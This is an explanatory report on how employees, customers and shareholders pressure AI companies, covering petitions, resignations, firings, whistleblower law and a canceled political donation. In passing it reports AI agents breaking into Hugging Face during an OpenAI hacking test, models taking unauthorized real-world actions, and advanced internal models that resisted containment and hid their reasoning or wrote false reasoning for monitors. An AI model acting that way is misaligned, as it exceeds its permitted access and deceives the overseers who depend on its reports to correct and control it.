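# Pressure on AI companies through employees, customers and shareholders

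## Who is pressing AI companies, and what do they want?

Campaigns to change how AI companies behave often work through the companies' employees, customers and shareholders. Employees circulate petitions, refuse certain work or resign. Customers cancel subscriptions or set conditions before they buy. Shareholders put requests to a vote at the annual meeting or sell their shares. Each group can withhold something the company needs, and most can put public pressure on it, though none can pass a law or give the company orders.

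The campaigners use these same methods for different reasons. Some fear that AI could wipe out humanity. Others object to military contracts, executives' political donations, the replacement of workers or the electricity that data centers use. A company could meet one group's demands without satisfying the others.

### The companies

Seven companies face most of the pressure. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude, are primarily AI companies. Google, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon are older and larger, and AI is one business among several for them. The seventh, Elon Musk's rocket company SpaceX, took over his AI company xAI, which makes the chatbot Grok. Companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models are called frontier labs. Microsoft and Amazon build models too, but campaigners care at least as much about the money and computing power they supply to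 other labs.

| Company | Who owns and controls it | Where its revenue comes from |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Not listed; a nonprofit foundation controls it, and Microsoft held 27% in October 2025 | ChatGPT subscriptions and sales to businesses |
| Anthropic | Listed since November 2026; its founders hold 50.1% of the general vote, and a trust elects most directors | Mostly usage fees from businesses; some subscriptions |
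| Google (Alphabet) | Listed; its two founders hold most of the votes | Mostly advertising; also cloud computing |
| Meta | Listed; Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes | Almost entirely advertising |
| Microsoft | Listed; one vote per share, with no controlling owner | Business software and cloud computing |
| Amazon | Listed; one vote per share, with no controlling owner | Retail, cloud computing and advertising |
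| SpaceX | Listed since June 2026; Musk held 85.1% of the votes before the listing | Starlink internet, launches, and an AI division that leases out computers and runs Grok and X |

A company's ownership determines which tools campaigners have. OpenAI became a public benefit corporation in 2025 but remained under its nonprofit foundation, as Fortune (2025) reported. It now expects to sell shares to the public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026), and until then ordinary investors have no vote. Founders have voting control at Anthropic, according to its *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), and at SpaceX, according to Axios' *Elon Musk's SpaceX IPO filing is out* (2026). As at Google and Meta, other shareholders in these two companies can embarrass the management but cannot outvote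 it.

How much a group of customers can hurt an AI company by leaving depends on how much of its revenue they supply. OpenAI took in about $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to The Information's *OpenAI Revenue Jumps to $10 Billion in Third Quarter*. Its president, Greg Brockman, said that business customers now supplied more than half of revenue (Blake, 2026, *OpenAI Valuation Nears $1.4T as Revenue Hits $10B*). Even a total consumer boycott would therefore leave most of the company's revenue intact. A boycott might also be hard to see from outside. Mills (2026), in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported*, put the company's annualized revenue at $50 billion, not the $70 billion previously reported. If public figures can be off by that much, outsiders can't use them to detect a few hundred thousand canceled subscriptions.

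Anthropic relies more on business customers. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, found in the company's filing for its stock market listing that its revenue in the first half of 2026 was $16.28 billion, roughly 80 percent of it from companies that pay by use. Many of those customers can cut their use or leave with little or no notice, but Anthropic has promised at least $475 billion for future cloud computing and owes much of it regardless of its sales. On paper, that makes a walkout by business customers very dangerous to Anthropic, which has been offering discounts to those who sign multi-year contracts they cannot cancel.

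In practice, growth has made up for almost all lost revenue. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* that the company's revenue rose from $4.7 billion in the first quarter of 2026 to $11.6 billion in the second. If a boycott had removed a tenth of the second quarter's revenue, the remainder would still have been more than twice the first quarter's.

The seven companies also have financial ties to one another, which makes it harder to punish one and reward another. Just after Anthropic's listing, Amazon held 14.6 percent of the company and Google 13.4 percent, both without a general vote, according to Zinner (2026), in *Anthropic After the IPO*. SpaceX's AI division had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, and *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) lists computing capacity leased to Anthropic and Google among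 the sources. In May, Axios reported that Anthropic's contract was worth $1.25 billion a month. If Anthropic paid that rate throughout the quarter, it supplied about half of the division's revenue. A customer who switches from Grok to Claude because they dislike Musk therefore still pays Musk's company indirectly.

### Exit, voice and what they cost

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) gives the standard account of how people respond to an organization that disappoints them. They can withdraw their labor, business or money, which he called exit, or stay and object, which he called voice. Resigning, canceling a subscription and selling shares are forms of exit. Petitions, customers' demands for better contract terms and shareholder proposals (investors' requests that go to a vote at the annual meeting) are forms of voice.

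Exit is quick and needs nobody's agreement, but it gives managers little information. A manager who sees subscriptions fall does not learn whether the price, a rival's better model or a defense contract drove people away. Voice lets people explain their reasons, but it takes effort and can expose them to retaliation, and managers can ignore it.

Exit and voice can undermine each other. Hirschman started from the Nigerian railway, which kept performing badly even though trucks competed with it for freight. The shippers who cared most about good service, and were most likely to have fought for a better railway, had switched to trucks. The lost revenue didn't worry the managers much either, because the state covered their deficits. A frontier lab could similarly lose the people most likely to push for change if the researchers most worried about safety all left, and a lab with enough money from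 investors can withstand lost sales for some time. Zinner reports that Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from its share sales in November 2026.

Leaving and objecting can also reinforce each other. An objection carries more weight when the person making it could plausibly leave. Hirschman thought loyalty helped here, because people who feel attached to an organization are slower to leave and so have time to object first. Some people do both at once. Curi (2026) reported in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and publicly attacked its safety practices, several colleagues who stayed endorsed the criticism.

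Whichever form it takes, pressure works by making refusal more damaging to the company. Part of the damage is direct, through lost staff, sales or capital. The direct damage is smaller the more fully someone else would do the work or buy the product. A single chatbot subscriber paying $20 a month is easy to replace, but an elite AI researcher is not, and Curi reports pay packages in the hundreds of millions of dollars for the most sought-after researchers.

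The indirect harm to a company comes from other people's reactions. A petition doesn't reduce this quarter's revenue, but it may put off recruits, give reporters a story and show legislators that the company's own experts are uneasy. These effects can easily outweigh the direct loss. They are also much harder to measure, so campaigners can be tempted to assume they occur.

Giving in to employees can also hurt a company's standing with others. After OpenAI's researchers had pushed the company toward accepting regulation, a person close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" the company and that it no longer led on policy. A White House official disagreed and called OpenAI an incredible partner. Still, executives who do what their scientists want may lose influence in Washington.

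### What the campaigns ask for

The demands differ most in how much the company would have to change. Shareholders tend to request disclosure, which usually requires the least change. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm, has asked Google, Meta and Microsoft to report on the risk that their AI tools spread false information. The AFL-CIO, the main federation of American labor unions, has asked Apple and Netflix to report on how they use AI in their businesses. A company can meet such a request without changing its products, though critics can later hold the company to what it published.

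Other campaigns want limits on particular uses. No Tech for Apartheid, a campaign by employees and activists, wants Google and Amazon to drop a cloud computing contract with the Israeli government, and No Azure for Apartheid makes a similar demand of Microsoft. SAG-AFTRA, the American actors' union, wants performers to have a say over digital copies of themselves and to be paid for them. Amazon Employees for Climate Justice has asked Amazon to run its AI data centers on clean power and to keep its AI out of surveillance and deportation. Meeting these demands would mean giving up a contract or a line of business, but most of them would not affect the development of more capable models.

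Some critics also object to AI executives' political conduct. The consumer campaign QuitGPT urged people to cancel ChatGPT partly because of Brockman's donation to a group supporting President Trump. Some OpenAI researchers openly criticized another recipient, a political group that promotes the AI industry's interests. The demand here is about how executives use their money and influence, so a company could fully meet it without changing the systems it builds.

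Other demands concern the technology more directly. One is for outside audits, in which independent experts check a company's safety claims, and another is for companies to support regulation. Employees have been the most visible advocates of both. Researchers and other staff told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation toward working with state lawmakers. The company backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, a California bill on independent audits. One advantage for a company of supporting a law rather than acting alone is that the law also binds its competitors.

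The demands that would cost AI companies the most concern the pace of development. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies backed the Pacing the Frontier statement, by Curi's count. In 2023, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with extreme risks from technology, asked all labs to pause training their most powerful models for at least six months. PauseAI, a volunteer movement, wants an international treaty that would halt such training until people know how to do it safely. ControlAI, an advocacy group, wants governments to prohibit AI that surpasses human intelligence. Stop AI, whose members have blockaded OpenAI's offices, demands a permanent ban on AI that matches all human abilities.

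A single company cannot enact a treaty or a general ban. It can only stop alone, which would give its rivals the lead, or say publicly that it would stop if the others did. Groups that want a halt therefore direct much of their effort at governments, and they press companies partly to reach legislators.

Coalitions make these differences harder to see. The organizations endorsing *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI, include PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute, along with SAG-AFTRA, the American Federation of Teachers, the Congress of Christian Leaders, Progressive Democrats of America and the conservative Institute for Family Studies. That breadth helps show politicians that unease about AI crosses party lines, but it is less useful to an executive who wants to know what would end the pressure, since the teachers' union and PauseAI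 would probably give different answers.

### How to tell whether a campaign worked

Campaigns are quick to announce victory, and companies rarely admit that pressure changed their decisions. Three tests help to assess these claims: whether the company changed something specific, whether the campaign helped to cause the change, and whether the change lasted. A campaign that gets headlines and signatures but no specific change has won only attention. A specific change in the direction the campaign wanted is a concession, though many concessions are small, reversible or already planned.

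Brockman's political giving shows how the tests apply. He had planned to give another $25 million to the industry group that researchers had criticized, but scrapped the plan. That easily passes the first test, but the second is less certain. The researchers' criticism came before the decision and fits it well, but people close to the companies also told Curi that executives were adapting to a political backlash against AI and to greater scrutiny after safety incidents. A spokesperson attributed OpenAI's policy positions more generally to what the company was seeing in its own technology, above all how fast its capabilities were advancing. Employees have a motive to overstate their influence and the company has a motive to play it down, so neither account settles the matter. It is too early to apply the third test, because Brockman could still donate later and Curi was writing in October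 2026, too soon after the decision to know whether he will.

In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on computers by themselves) broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing their hacking skills. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". In August it announced a two-week pause in some of its training, as Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules...* (2026), and in November California sued the company over the attack, according to the Los Angeles Times. This safety incident complicates the second test more than any other because it gave executives strong reasons of their own to tighten safety while employees and outside groups were demanding it. A campaign that claims credit for a safety measure adopted after July 2026 needs better evidence than timing, such as a close match between the measure and an earlier demand, or testimony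 from the people who made the decision.

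## Why do AI companies need to keep their researchers' goodwill?

AI companies can't get more people who know how to train a frontier model just by spending money, as they can with computers. Few people have ever trained one, because only a few companies own enough computers to learn on. In 智能涌现's *从实习生日薪5000，到上亿年薪，AI人才争夺陷入疯狂*, a Chinese report on the hiring race, a recruiter estimates that about 200 people in China could lead a large-scale pretraining run, the first and most expensive stage of building a model. According to IT之家's *硅谷AI抢人大战，光砸钱已经不够用了* (2026), a recruiter for Cursor, an American maker of programming tools, assumes that only 50 people in the world could do certain jobs well, and he pursues those 50.

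### Where researchers' power comes from

Because AI researchers are scarce, companies offer some of them very high pay. In July 2025, reports spread that Meta had offered some researchers signing bonuses of up to $100 million. A Meta spokesperson denied that anyone had received such a bonus and said the figure combined several kinds of pay. *AI 人才的天价年薪，定价权握在买方账本手里* (宁, 2026) recounts that Anthropic co-founder Ben Mann confirmed Meta was making large offers and called them cheap compared with the value such people create. The argument for paying so much is that a failed training run can waste tens of millions of yuan in a few days, so someone who prevents one failure may earn back several years' salary.

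Estimates of top AI pay in China vary widely. ChinaTechNews' *Senior AI Talent Leaves China's Tech Giants in Wave of 100-Plus Moves* (2026) puts it at 20 million yuan ($2.78 million) a year, while 智能涌现 reports packages above 100 million yuan for a few people at each company. Many of these numbers come from recruiters, who benefit from high figures. But pay has risen even for interns. Doctoral students interning in core areas at ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba can now earn 5,000 yuan or more a day, about half of what the average doctoral intern earned in a month two years earlier.

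Researchers who leave can usually start elsewhere immediately. California law voids nearly all contracts that bar people from joining a competitor, and competitors are eager to hire them. On July 27, 2026, Lilian Weng announced that she was leaving Thinking Machines Lab, a startup she had co-founded, because she was exhausted. Two days later, she was reported to have joined OpenAI, according to 新智元's *Anthropic CEO急了* (2026). ChinaTechNews reports that roughly 30 of the nearly 70 specialists who left ByteDance's main model team over the past year went to Tencent.

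Researchers who leave also take knowledge with them. They know the model's "recipe", the term researchers use for its size, mix of data, order of training steps and the many tricks that made it work. Much of this knowledge comes from unpublished failed experiments. A rival that hires the person who ran them can avoid repeating them. 智能涌现 reports that some candidates reveal their team's methods as early as the job interview.

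When well-known people leave, a company can lose more than their work. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, left in August 2026 with three senior researchers to start a company. Alphabet's market value fell by more than 1 trillion yuan, or roughly $150 billion, after the news (万, 2026, *年薪千万不如估值百亿，AI大神“看不上”大厂*). Axios had already reported that low morale and departures were partly to blame for a delay to Google's next model, Gemini 3.5 Pro. That delay may be more telling than the fall in market value, because share prices move for many reasons.

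Researchers also have inside knowledge that matters more to the public, such as what unreleased models can do, how well the safeguards work and which tests went badly. Companies have only weak duties to disclose this, so outsiders may first hear of a problem through a warning from inside. People tend to believe such warnings because the person giving them usually has money and a career at stake. A charge of recklessness is harder to dismiss when it comes from someone whose wealth depends on the lab's success than when it comes from a competitor, whose motive may be rivalry.

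Companies therefore want goodwill as well as signed contracts. IT之家 reports that the most sought-after people may hold several enormous offers at once, and may then choose based on whether they believe in a company's mission and team. An OpenAI investor told Curi that AI chief executives must put safety first and embrace regulation if they want to keep their best researchers. That may be less true of some researchers. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has reportedly warned colleagues that more and more recruits come for the money and not the mission. Such recruits would probably worry more about a falling share price than a weakened safety policy.

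Researchers also leave so often that an employer may learn little from a single departure. According to figures 宁 cites, Meta hired 778 research scientists in a year and lost 785. Anthropic's researchers had a median tenure of 0.8 years, partly because the company had hired so many new ones. A researcher who leaves over safety looks much like one who leaves for a raise, unless they explain why or leave with others.

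### The revolt of November 2023

OpenAI's employees came very close to leaving together in November 2023. On Friday, November 17, the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors. Greg Brockman resigned as president the same day. Investors were furious but had no vote. By Monday morning Microsoft, the largest investor, had announced that it would hire both men to run a new AI research group.

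That Monday, employees published an open letter saying they might leave for Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought back Altman and Brockman. They said Microsoft had promised a job to every OpenAI employee. More than 700 of about 770 employees signed, including Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who as a director had voted to remove Altman three days earlier. Late on Tuesday, OpenAI announced that Altman would return. Only one of the four directors who had removed him stayed on the board.

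No other staff action at an AI company has won so much so quickly, but the letter made no safety demand, such as a change in how OpenAI built or released its models. It also differed from protests over how a company's technology is used, such as Google staff's 2018 protest against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract to analyze drone footage. If anything, the revolt weakened a safety measure. OpenAI had put a nonprofit board in charge so that someone could overrule its commercial interests, and the first time the board removed a chief executive, the staff made the decision impossible to carry out.

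Conditions were unusually favorable for the employees who signed. A wealthy company had offered to hire them all, so none of them risked unemployment. Besides their loyalty to Altman, they had a financial reason to want him back, because his removal put in doubt a planned share sale that valued OpenAI at about $86 billion and would have let many of them cash in. A demand to slow down or to delay a profitable model would split the staff, and many would lose money if it succeeded.

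### What weakens it

Researchers receive much of their pay in company shares that arrive over several years, and they normally lose any shares that have not yet arrived, called unvested equity, when they leave. *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026) cites self-reported figures that put the median pay of an Anthropic engineer at about $557,000 a year, 44 to 57 percent of it in equity. If that equity came from a four-year grant arriving in equal parts, an engineer who left after the first year would lose shares worth about $735,000 to $950,000 when granted, and more if the price had risen. A competitor may make up the loss to hire someone away, but nobody is likely to do that for a person who leaves to criticize the industry. Unvested equity therefore discourages whistleblowing more than it discourages changing jobs.

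Until 2024, OpenAI required departing staff to sign an agreement never to disparage the company or lose the equity that had already vested. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who resigned that year because he no longer trusted the company to act responsibly, refused to sign and put nearly $2 million at risk, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). After reporters exposed the terms in May 2024, OpenAI dropped them and told former employees that it would not take their equity. Press coverage forced this concession, which corrected an employment practice but did not change how OpenAI built its models.

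Kokotajlo and 12 others followed it in June with an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (Hilton, Kokotajlo, Kumar and colleagues, 2024). They argued that insiders were among the few people who could hold AI companies to account, and that confidentiality agreements let them complain only to the companies that might be at fault. They asked companies to drop bans on criticism about risks, to tolerate open criticism, and to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent body. They also asked companies not to punish people who made confidential information public after other routes had failed.

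Eleven of the 13 signers were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from the AI lab Google DeepMind. All four who still worked at OpenAI were nervous enough to sign anonymously.

A company can also fire its critics. In 2023 OpenAI faced losing more than nine in ten employees, which it could not have survived in any recognizable form, but it can survive losing one or two. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Outsiders have almost no way to tell who is right, and neither do colleagues who are wondering whether to speak up.

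In the longer run, researchers may become easier to replace. Weng's reported job at OpenAI is to lead work on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI. As models take over more of the research, a lab will need fewer people to write code and run experiments, and threats to quit will matter less. For a while, automation could make the best researchers more valuable, since each would direct far more work. But it would also leave fewer people inside the lab who could notice and report a problem. Even without automation, 宁 argues, the extraordinary pay goes to people with whatever skill is currently the bottleneck, and depends on a few giant companies continuing to spend. Researchers could lose much of their bargaining power in a downturn.

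### The firings of October 2026

On October 1, 2026, OpenAI confirmed that it had parted with Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, three employees who worked on safety. Wang had coined the term "pacing", which the Pacing the Frontier statement later made popular. CBS News' *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information* quotes a spokesperson as saying an internal investigation had found that the three mishandled sensitive information outside company procedures. The following week, OpenAI called this a "breach of trust" and said that the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but gave no further details, according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026).

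The three gave their own account in an open letter to the company's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*:

- Korbak was the technical contact for METR, the outside evaluator that OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face break-in. He said that OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, and replied that talking to METR was his job. The letter adds that OpenAI was still writing its rules for such work while the investigation was under way.
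- Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning readable by human monitors. By the letter's account, he had discussed this with directors and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- Wang had permission to use an executive's email account for recruiting. When she no longer needed it she asked the IT department to remove her access, which it failed to do. She then opened a sensitive email by accident and told the executive within minutes.

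They also denied leaking information to the press about a new type of model that would be harder to monitor. Balesni wrote separately that OpenAI had fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

Neither side disputes that Korbak and Balesni dealt with outsiders or that Wang saw an email not meant for her. They disagree about whether OpenAI had permitted the contacts and whether the contacts and the email were the real reasons for the firings. OpenAI has not published its findings, so the public cannot settle either question.

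Whichever account is correct, the firings could still frighten other employees. Safety work often requires talking to evaluators and other labs, and employees who don't know which conversations are allowed may avoid them all. Korbak and colleagues said this was already happening, but that was an impression they formed after leaving, and nobody has measured the effect. They asked OpenAI to write clear rules for outside collaboration and to keep its promise to give independent evaluators ongoing access. Their letter ends with "OpenAI is nothing without its people", the slogan employees posted during the 2023 revolt.

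### What the law protects

American employers can generally dismiss people for any reason the law doesn't forbid. The National Labor Relations Act forbids punishing most private-sector employees for acting together over pay or working conditions, even if they have no union. It doesn't cover supervisors, and it probably doesn't protect a petition about a model's danger to the public unless the signers can connect it to their own working conditions.

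No general federal law protects private-sector whistleblowers either. Congress has protected only reports of particular kinds of wrongdoing. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, for example, covers employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders. Anthropic's employees gained that protection when the company listed in November 2026. It would help someone who believed Anthropic had lied to investors about a model's safety, but not someone who thought the model was dangerous and the company had been honest about it.

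California law goes further. The state's general whistleblower law protects employees who report a suspected violation of any law to the government or to a manager. SB 53, its 2025 law on frontier AI, requires companies to publish safety plans, follow them and report serious incidents, so employees who report breaches of those duties are now protected too. SB 53 also protects some employees who report dangers that break no law. *Labor Code section 1107*, as reproduced by Public.Law, defines these "covered employees" as people responsible for "assessing, managing, or addressing" the risk of critical safety incidents. It is unclear how far that group extends beyond the safety team.

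| What the person does | Do California's whistleblower laws protect them? |
|---|---|
| Any employee tells the state attorney general that the company broke SB 53 | Yes |
| A covered employee tells the attorney general about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law | Yes |
| Another employee reports the same risk | Probably not |
| Any employee reports a smaller danger that breaks no law | No |
| Any employee tells a reporter | No |
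| A contractor or outside evaluator reports a danger | Generally not |

Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. It must also involve an AI model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping control. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that a danger that might kill 49 people would not count. Early drafts of the bill had covered contractors, according to the San Francisco Public Press.

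The law is fairly strong for the people it covers. Under the text in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107.1* (2025), once an employee shows that whistleblowing contributed to a firing, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have fired them anyway. Courts can order a company to stop retaliating while a case continues. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and pass what it receives to their directors every quarter, which meets part of what the 2024 letter asked for. However, the fine for retaliation is at most $10,000, an amount OpenAI took in about every eight seconds in the third quarter of 2026, so a lawsuit by the employee is a much greater deterrent.

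SB 53 would probably not have protected Korbak's conversations with METR, even if his account is entirely right. The law protects disclosures to the attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, but not to outside evaluators such as METR.

The federal *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would fill some of the gaps. It would protect employees and contractors anywhere in the country who report a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, health or national security. The danger would not have to threaten a minimum number of deaths. The bill was still in committee in July 2026, according to PolicySoup's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*. In June, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. A House discussion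 draft, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, has its own whistleblower section. None of the three had become law when Sayidali and colleagues reviewed them in August.

Gitau and colleagues, who work for groups that want the Grassley bill to pass, say it still leaves important gaps in protection. An employee who won a retaliation case could recover double back pay, but courts might not count unvested shares, which may be worth far more than the salary. An employee on a work visa who is fired could still lose the right to stay in the country. The bill also doesn't protect anyone who takes a warning to the public, even after the company and the government have ignored it.

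## What have staff petitions and public resignations changed?

American law gives little protection to AI company employees who warn the public, but many did so in 2026 anyway. Some resigned and published their reasons, more than a thousand signed a statement about slowing AI development, and others spoke to reporters anonymously. That year, OpenAI's president dropped a planned $25 million political donation, OpenAI endorsed two state AI bills, and both OpenAI and Anthropic let outside evaluators work inside their companies. Many employees wanted these changes, but executives also had other reasons to make them.

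### The February resignations

Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic quit publicly within days of each other in February. Some of them were responsible for building the companies' safeguards, according to *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026). Mrinank Sharma, who led a safeguards research team at Anthropic, wrote in a public farewell letter that the world was "in peril" from AI, bioweapons and other overlapping crises. He said he had often seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of a particular failure or ask it to change a policy.

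Zoë Hitzig left OpenAI as it began testing advertisements in ChatGPT, and explained why in a New York Times essay. She argued that people had told the chatbot about their medical fears and relationship problems, and that advertising would give OpenAI a reason to exploit what it knew about them. She suggested other ways to pay for free access, such as charging business customers more, but OpenAI kept running the ads.

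The press covered both resignations widely, but neither won a concession. OpenAI could have granted Hitzig's request, while Sharma made no specific request of Anthropic.

### *Pacing the Frontier*

The largest staff petition of the year appeared on July 28 with 1,134 signatures, according to Stan (2026) in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*. Its website, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), listed 1,171 a day later, and the total had passed 1,300 by September, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*. Korbak and colleagues count 394 OpenAI employees among the signers, a minority of the company's several thousand staff. In 2023, more than nine in ten OpenAI employees had signed the letter demanding Altman's return.

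The signers started from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to automating AI research. If the companies succeed, AI could advance faster than people can understand or control it, and society might need to buy time. But no company or country wants to slow down alone, and nobody yet has a way to slow everyone down together. The signers therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for a joint slowdown. They did not list the tools, but any agreement would need some way to check that rivals had slowed down. As Stan points out, the signers did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

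The executives who signed alongside their staff included Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google's head of AI safety. OpenAI and Anthropic also endorsed the statement as companies. OpenAI said it hoped to contribute to work led by the US government, and Anthropic said it was "glad to see broad agreement", according to ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Meta declined to comment.

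The endorsements are weak evidence that the statement changed executives' minds, because several were already moving towards its position. OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in the week before the statement appeared. Altman said in an interview the day it came out that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development". Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already proposed an international standards body for new models, and Altman, Musk and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had backed the idea.

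The US government has not given the signers what they asked for. Brockman and five other technology executives signed a safety accord with President Trump in the fall, according to 鉅亨網's *OpenAI總裁捐2500萬美元挺反監管陣營 安全承諾遭質疑*. They promised to accept independent audits and to prevent their AI from getting into systems unexpectedly. These promises are useful but would not give anyone a way to slow the whole industry.

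### Jacob Coxon's resignation

Coxon announced his resignation on September 7, after three years of researching how to train AI models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly. In his view, OpenAI's staff had not absorbed how much was at stake for civilization, while Anthropic's staff understood the danger but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as careful.

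Researchers had quit with similar warnings before, mostly from OpenAI. This time, two senior employees still at the company publicly agreed with much of what the departing researcher had said. Evan Hubinger leads Anthropic's work on alignment, the problem of making AI systems reliably do what people intend. He wrote that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans" and put the chance above 10 percent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads another safety team there, said that employees worried more the more senior they were. He said companies kept building anyway because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

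Hubinger's estimate was not unusual in the field. Nolan compares it with a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers, whose typical respondent put the chance of human extinction or a similar disaster at 5 percent, or 10 percent when asked about losing control of advanced AI. But a company can dismiss a survey more easily than its own head of alignment, and customers and investors were now hearing such an estimate from someone Anthropic employed to reduce the risk.

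Anthropic could have answered Coxon only by dropping out of the race or persuading its competitors to slow down with it; another safety test would not have been enough. Days later, Amodei published a three-step safety plan that included a coordinated slowdown by companies and countries, and Altman and Musk supported him, according to ABC News' *Zuckerberg distances Meta from calls for a coordinated approach* (2026). The plan went much further than the July statement, which had asked only for the means to slow down later.

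Coxon may have prompted Amodei to publish, but probably did not change his mind. Amodei had already signed the July statement, and models from both Anthropic and OpenAI had since taken unauthorized actions in the real world. His plan also allowed Anthropic to continue until others agreed to slow down, so Coxon's complaint about the race still applied.

Anthropic's staff had shown that they could criticize their employer harshly in public. OpenAI's staff had more reason for caution after the October firings.

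### The November warnings

The next warning came from more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with debates inside Anthropic and OpenAI, who spoke to Mills (2026) for *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*. They said that many employees no longer believed the newest internal models could be released safely. In tests, the models had proved difficult or impossible to contain. The most advanced ones sometimes hid their reasoning, or wrote a false version to satisfy the people monitoring them.

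Mills's sources disagreed about what to do. Some thought researchers could fix the problems, while others wanted companies to stop training new models. A third option under discussion was to keep the best models inside the companies and sell only limited access to them. Several employees feared that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with how serious the risks were.

Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the industry, described Mills's sources as "dozens of employees" in *Employees at OpenAI and Anthropic are panicking* (2026). That goes further than Mills did, since some of the people she interviewed worked outside the companies. His main objection, which doesn't depend on the number, is that chief executives with a large financial interest in releasing a model still decide whether to release it. He wants independent scientists to review models first, much as the US Food and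 Drug Administration reviews drugs.

OpenAI responded that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it had delayed the first stage of training for a recent model to allow for more security, and that "we may slow down or hold back even when it costs us". Both measures were in place before the article appeared, so it can't have caused them, though earlier private pressure from the same employees may have contributed.

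Anthropic's spokesperson also told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe". This is a serious problem for employees who campaign only against public release. The July signers were worried about AI that automates AI research, and a company could use such a model in its own laboratories without selling it. Agreeing to withhold a dangerous model from customers might therefore satisfy some critics while leaving much of the danger in place.

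### Brockman's canceled donation

The clearest case for staff influence concerns a political donation. Leading the Future is a super PAC, an American political group that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections. It campaigns against candidates who favor strict AI regulation. In 2025 it said that Brockman and his wife, Anna, would give it $50 million in two equal donations. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) describes most of what happened next.

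| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2025 | The Brockmans give the first $25 million |
| February 2026 | Leading the Future says the second $25 million will arrive by the end of March |
| End of March | The money has not arrived |
| May | Brockman says in an interview that he disagrees with some of the group's spending |
| June | OpenAI publicly distances itself from the group; ten days later, Brockman tells staff he has no plans to give more |
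| July | OpenAI employees say they will give more than $200,000 to a rival super PAC; OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face |
| September 30 | The New York Times reports Brockman's June message |

Brockman's message to staff is unusually good evidence because it shows how he explained his decision at the time. He wrote that he felt "terrible" that the group had become "so much of a distraction for people here". He also said he had been thinking hard about "how to turn the ship on it" (Yildirim, 2026, *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC*). Employees had been criticizing the donation as an attempt by OpenAI's leaders to block regulation. Managers were also paying attention to staff opinion. On June 1, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, showed employees a preview of a company post on AI policy and politics (Lovely, 2026, *How employees forced OpenAI's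 president to back down*).

OpenAI publicly distanced itself from Brockman's gift, saying that he had donated in a personal capacity and that "no outside political group speaks for OpenAI". This doesn't explain why he stopped giving, and his representative declined to comment.

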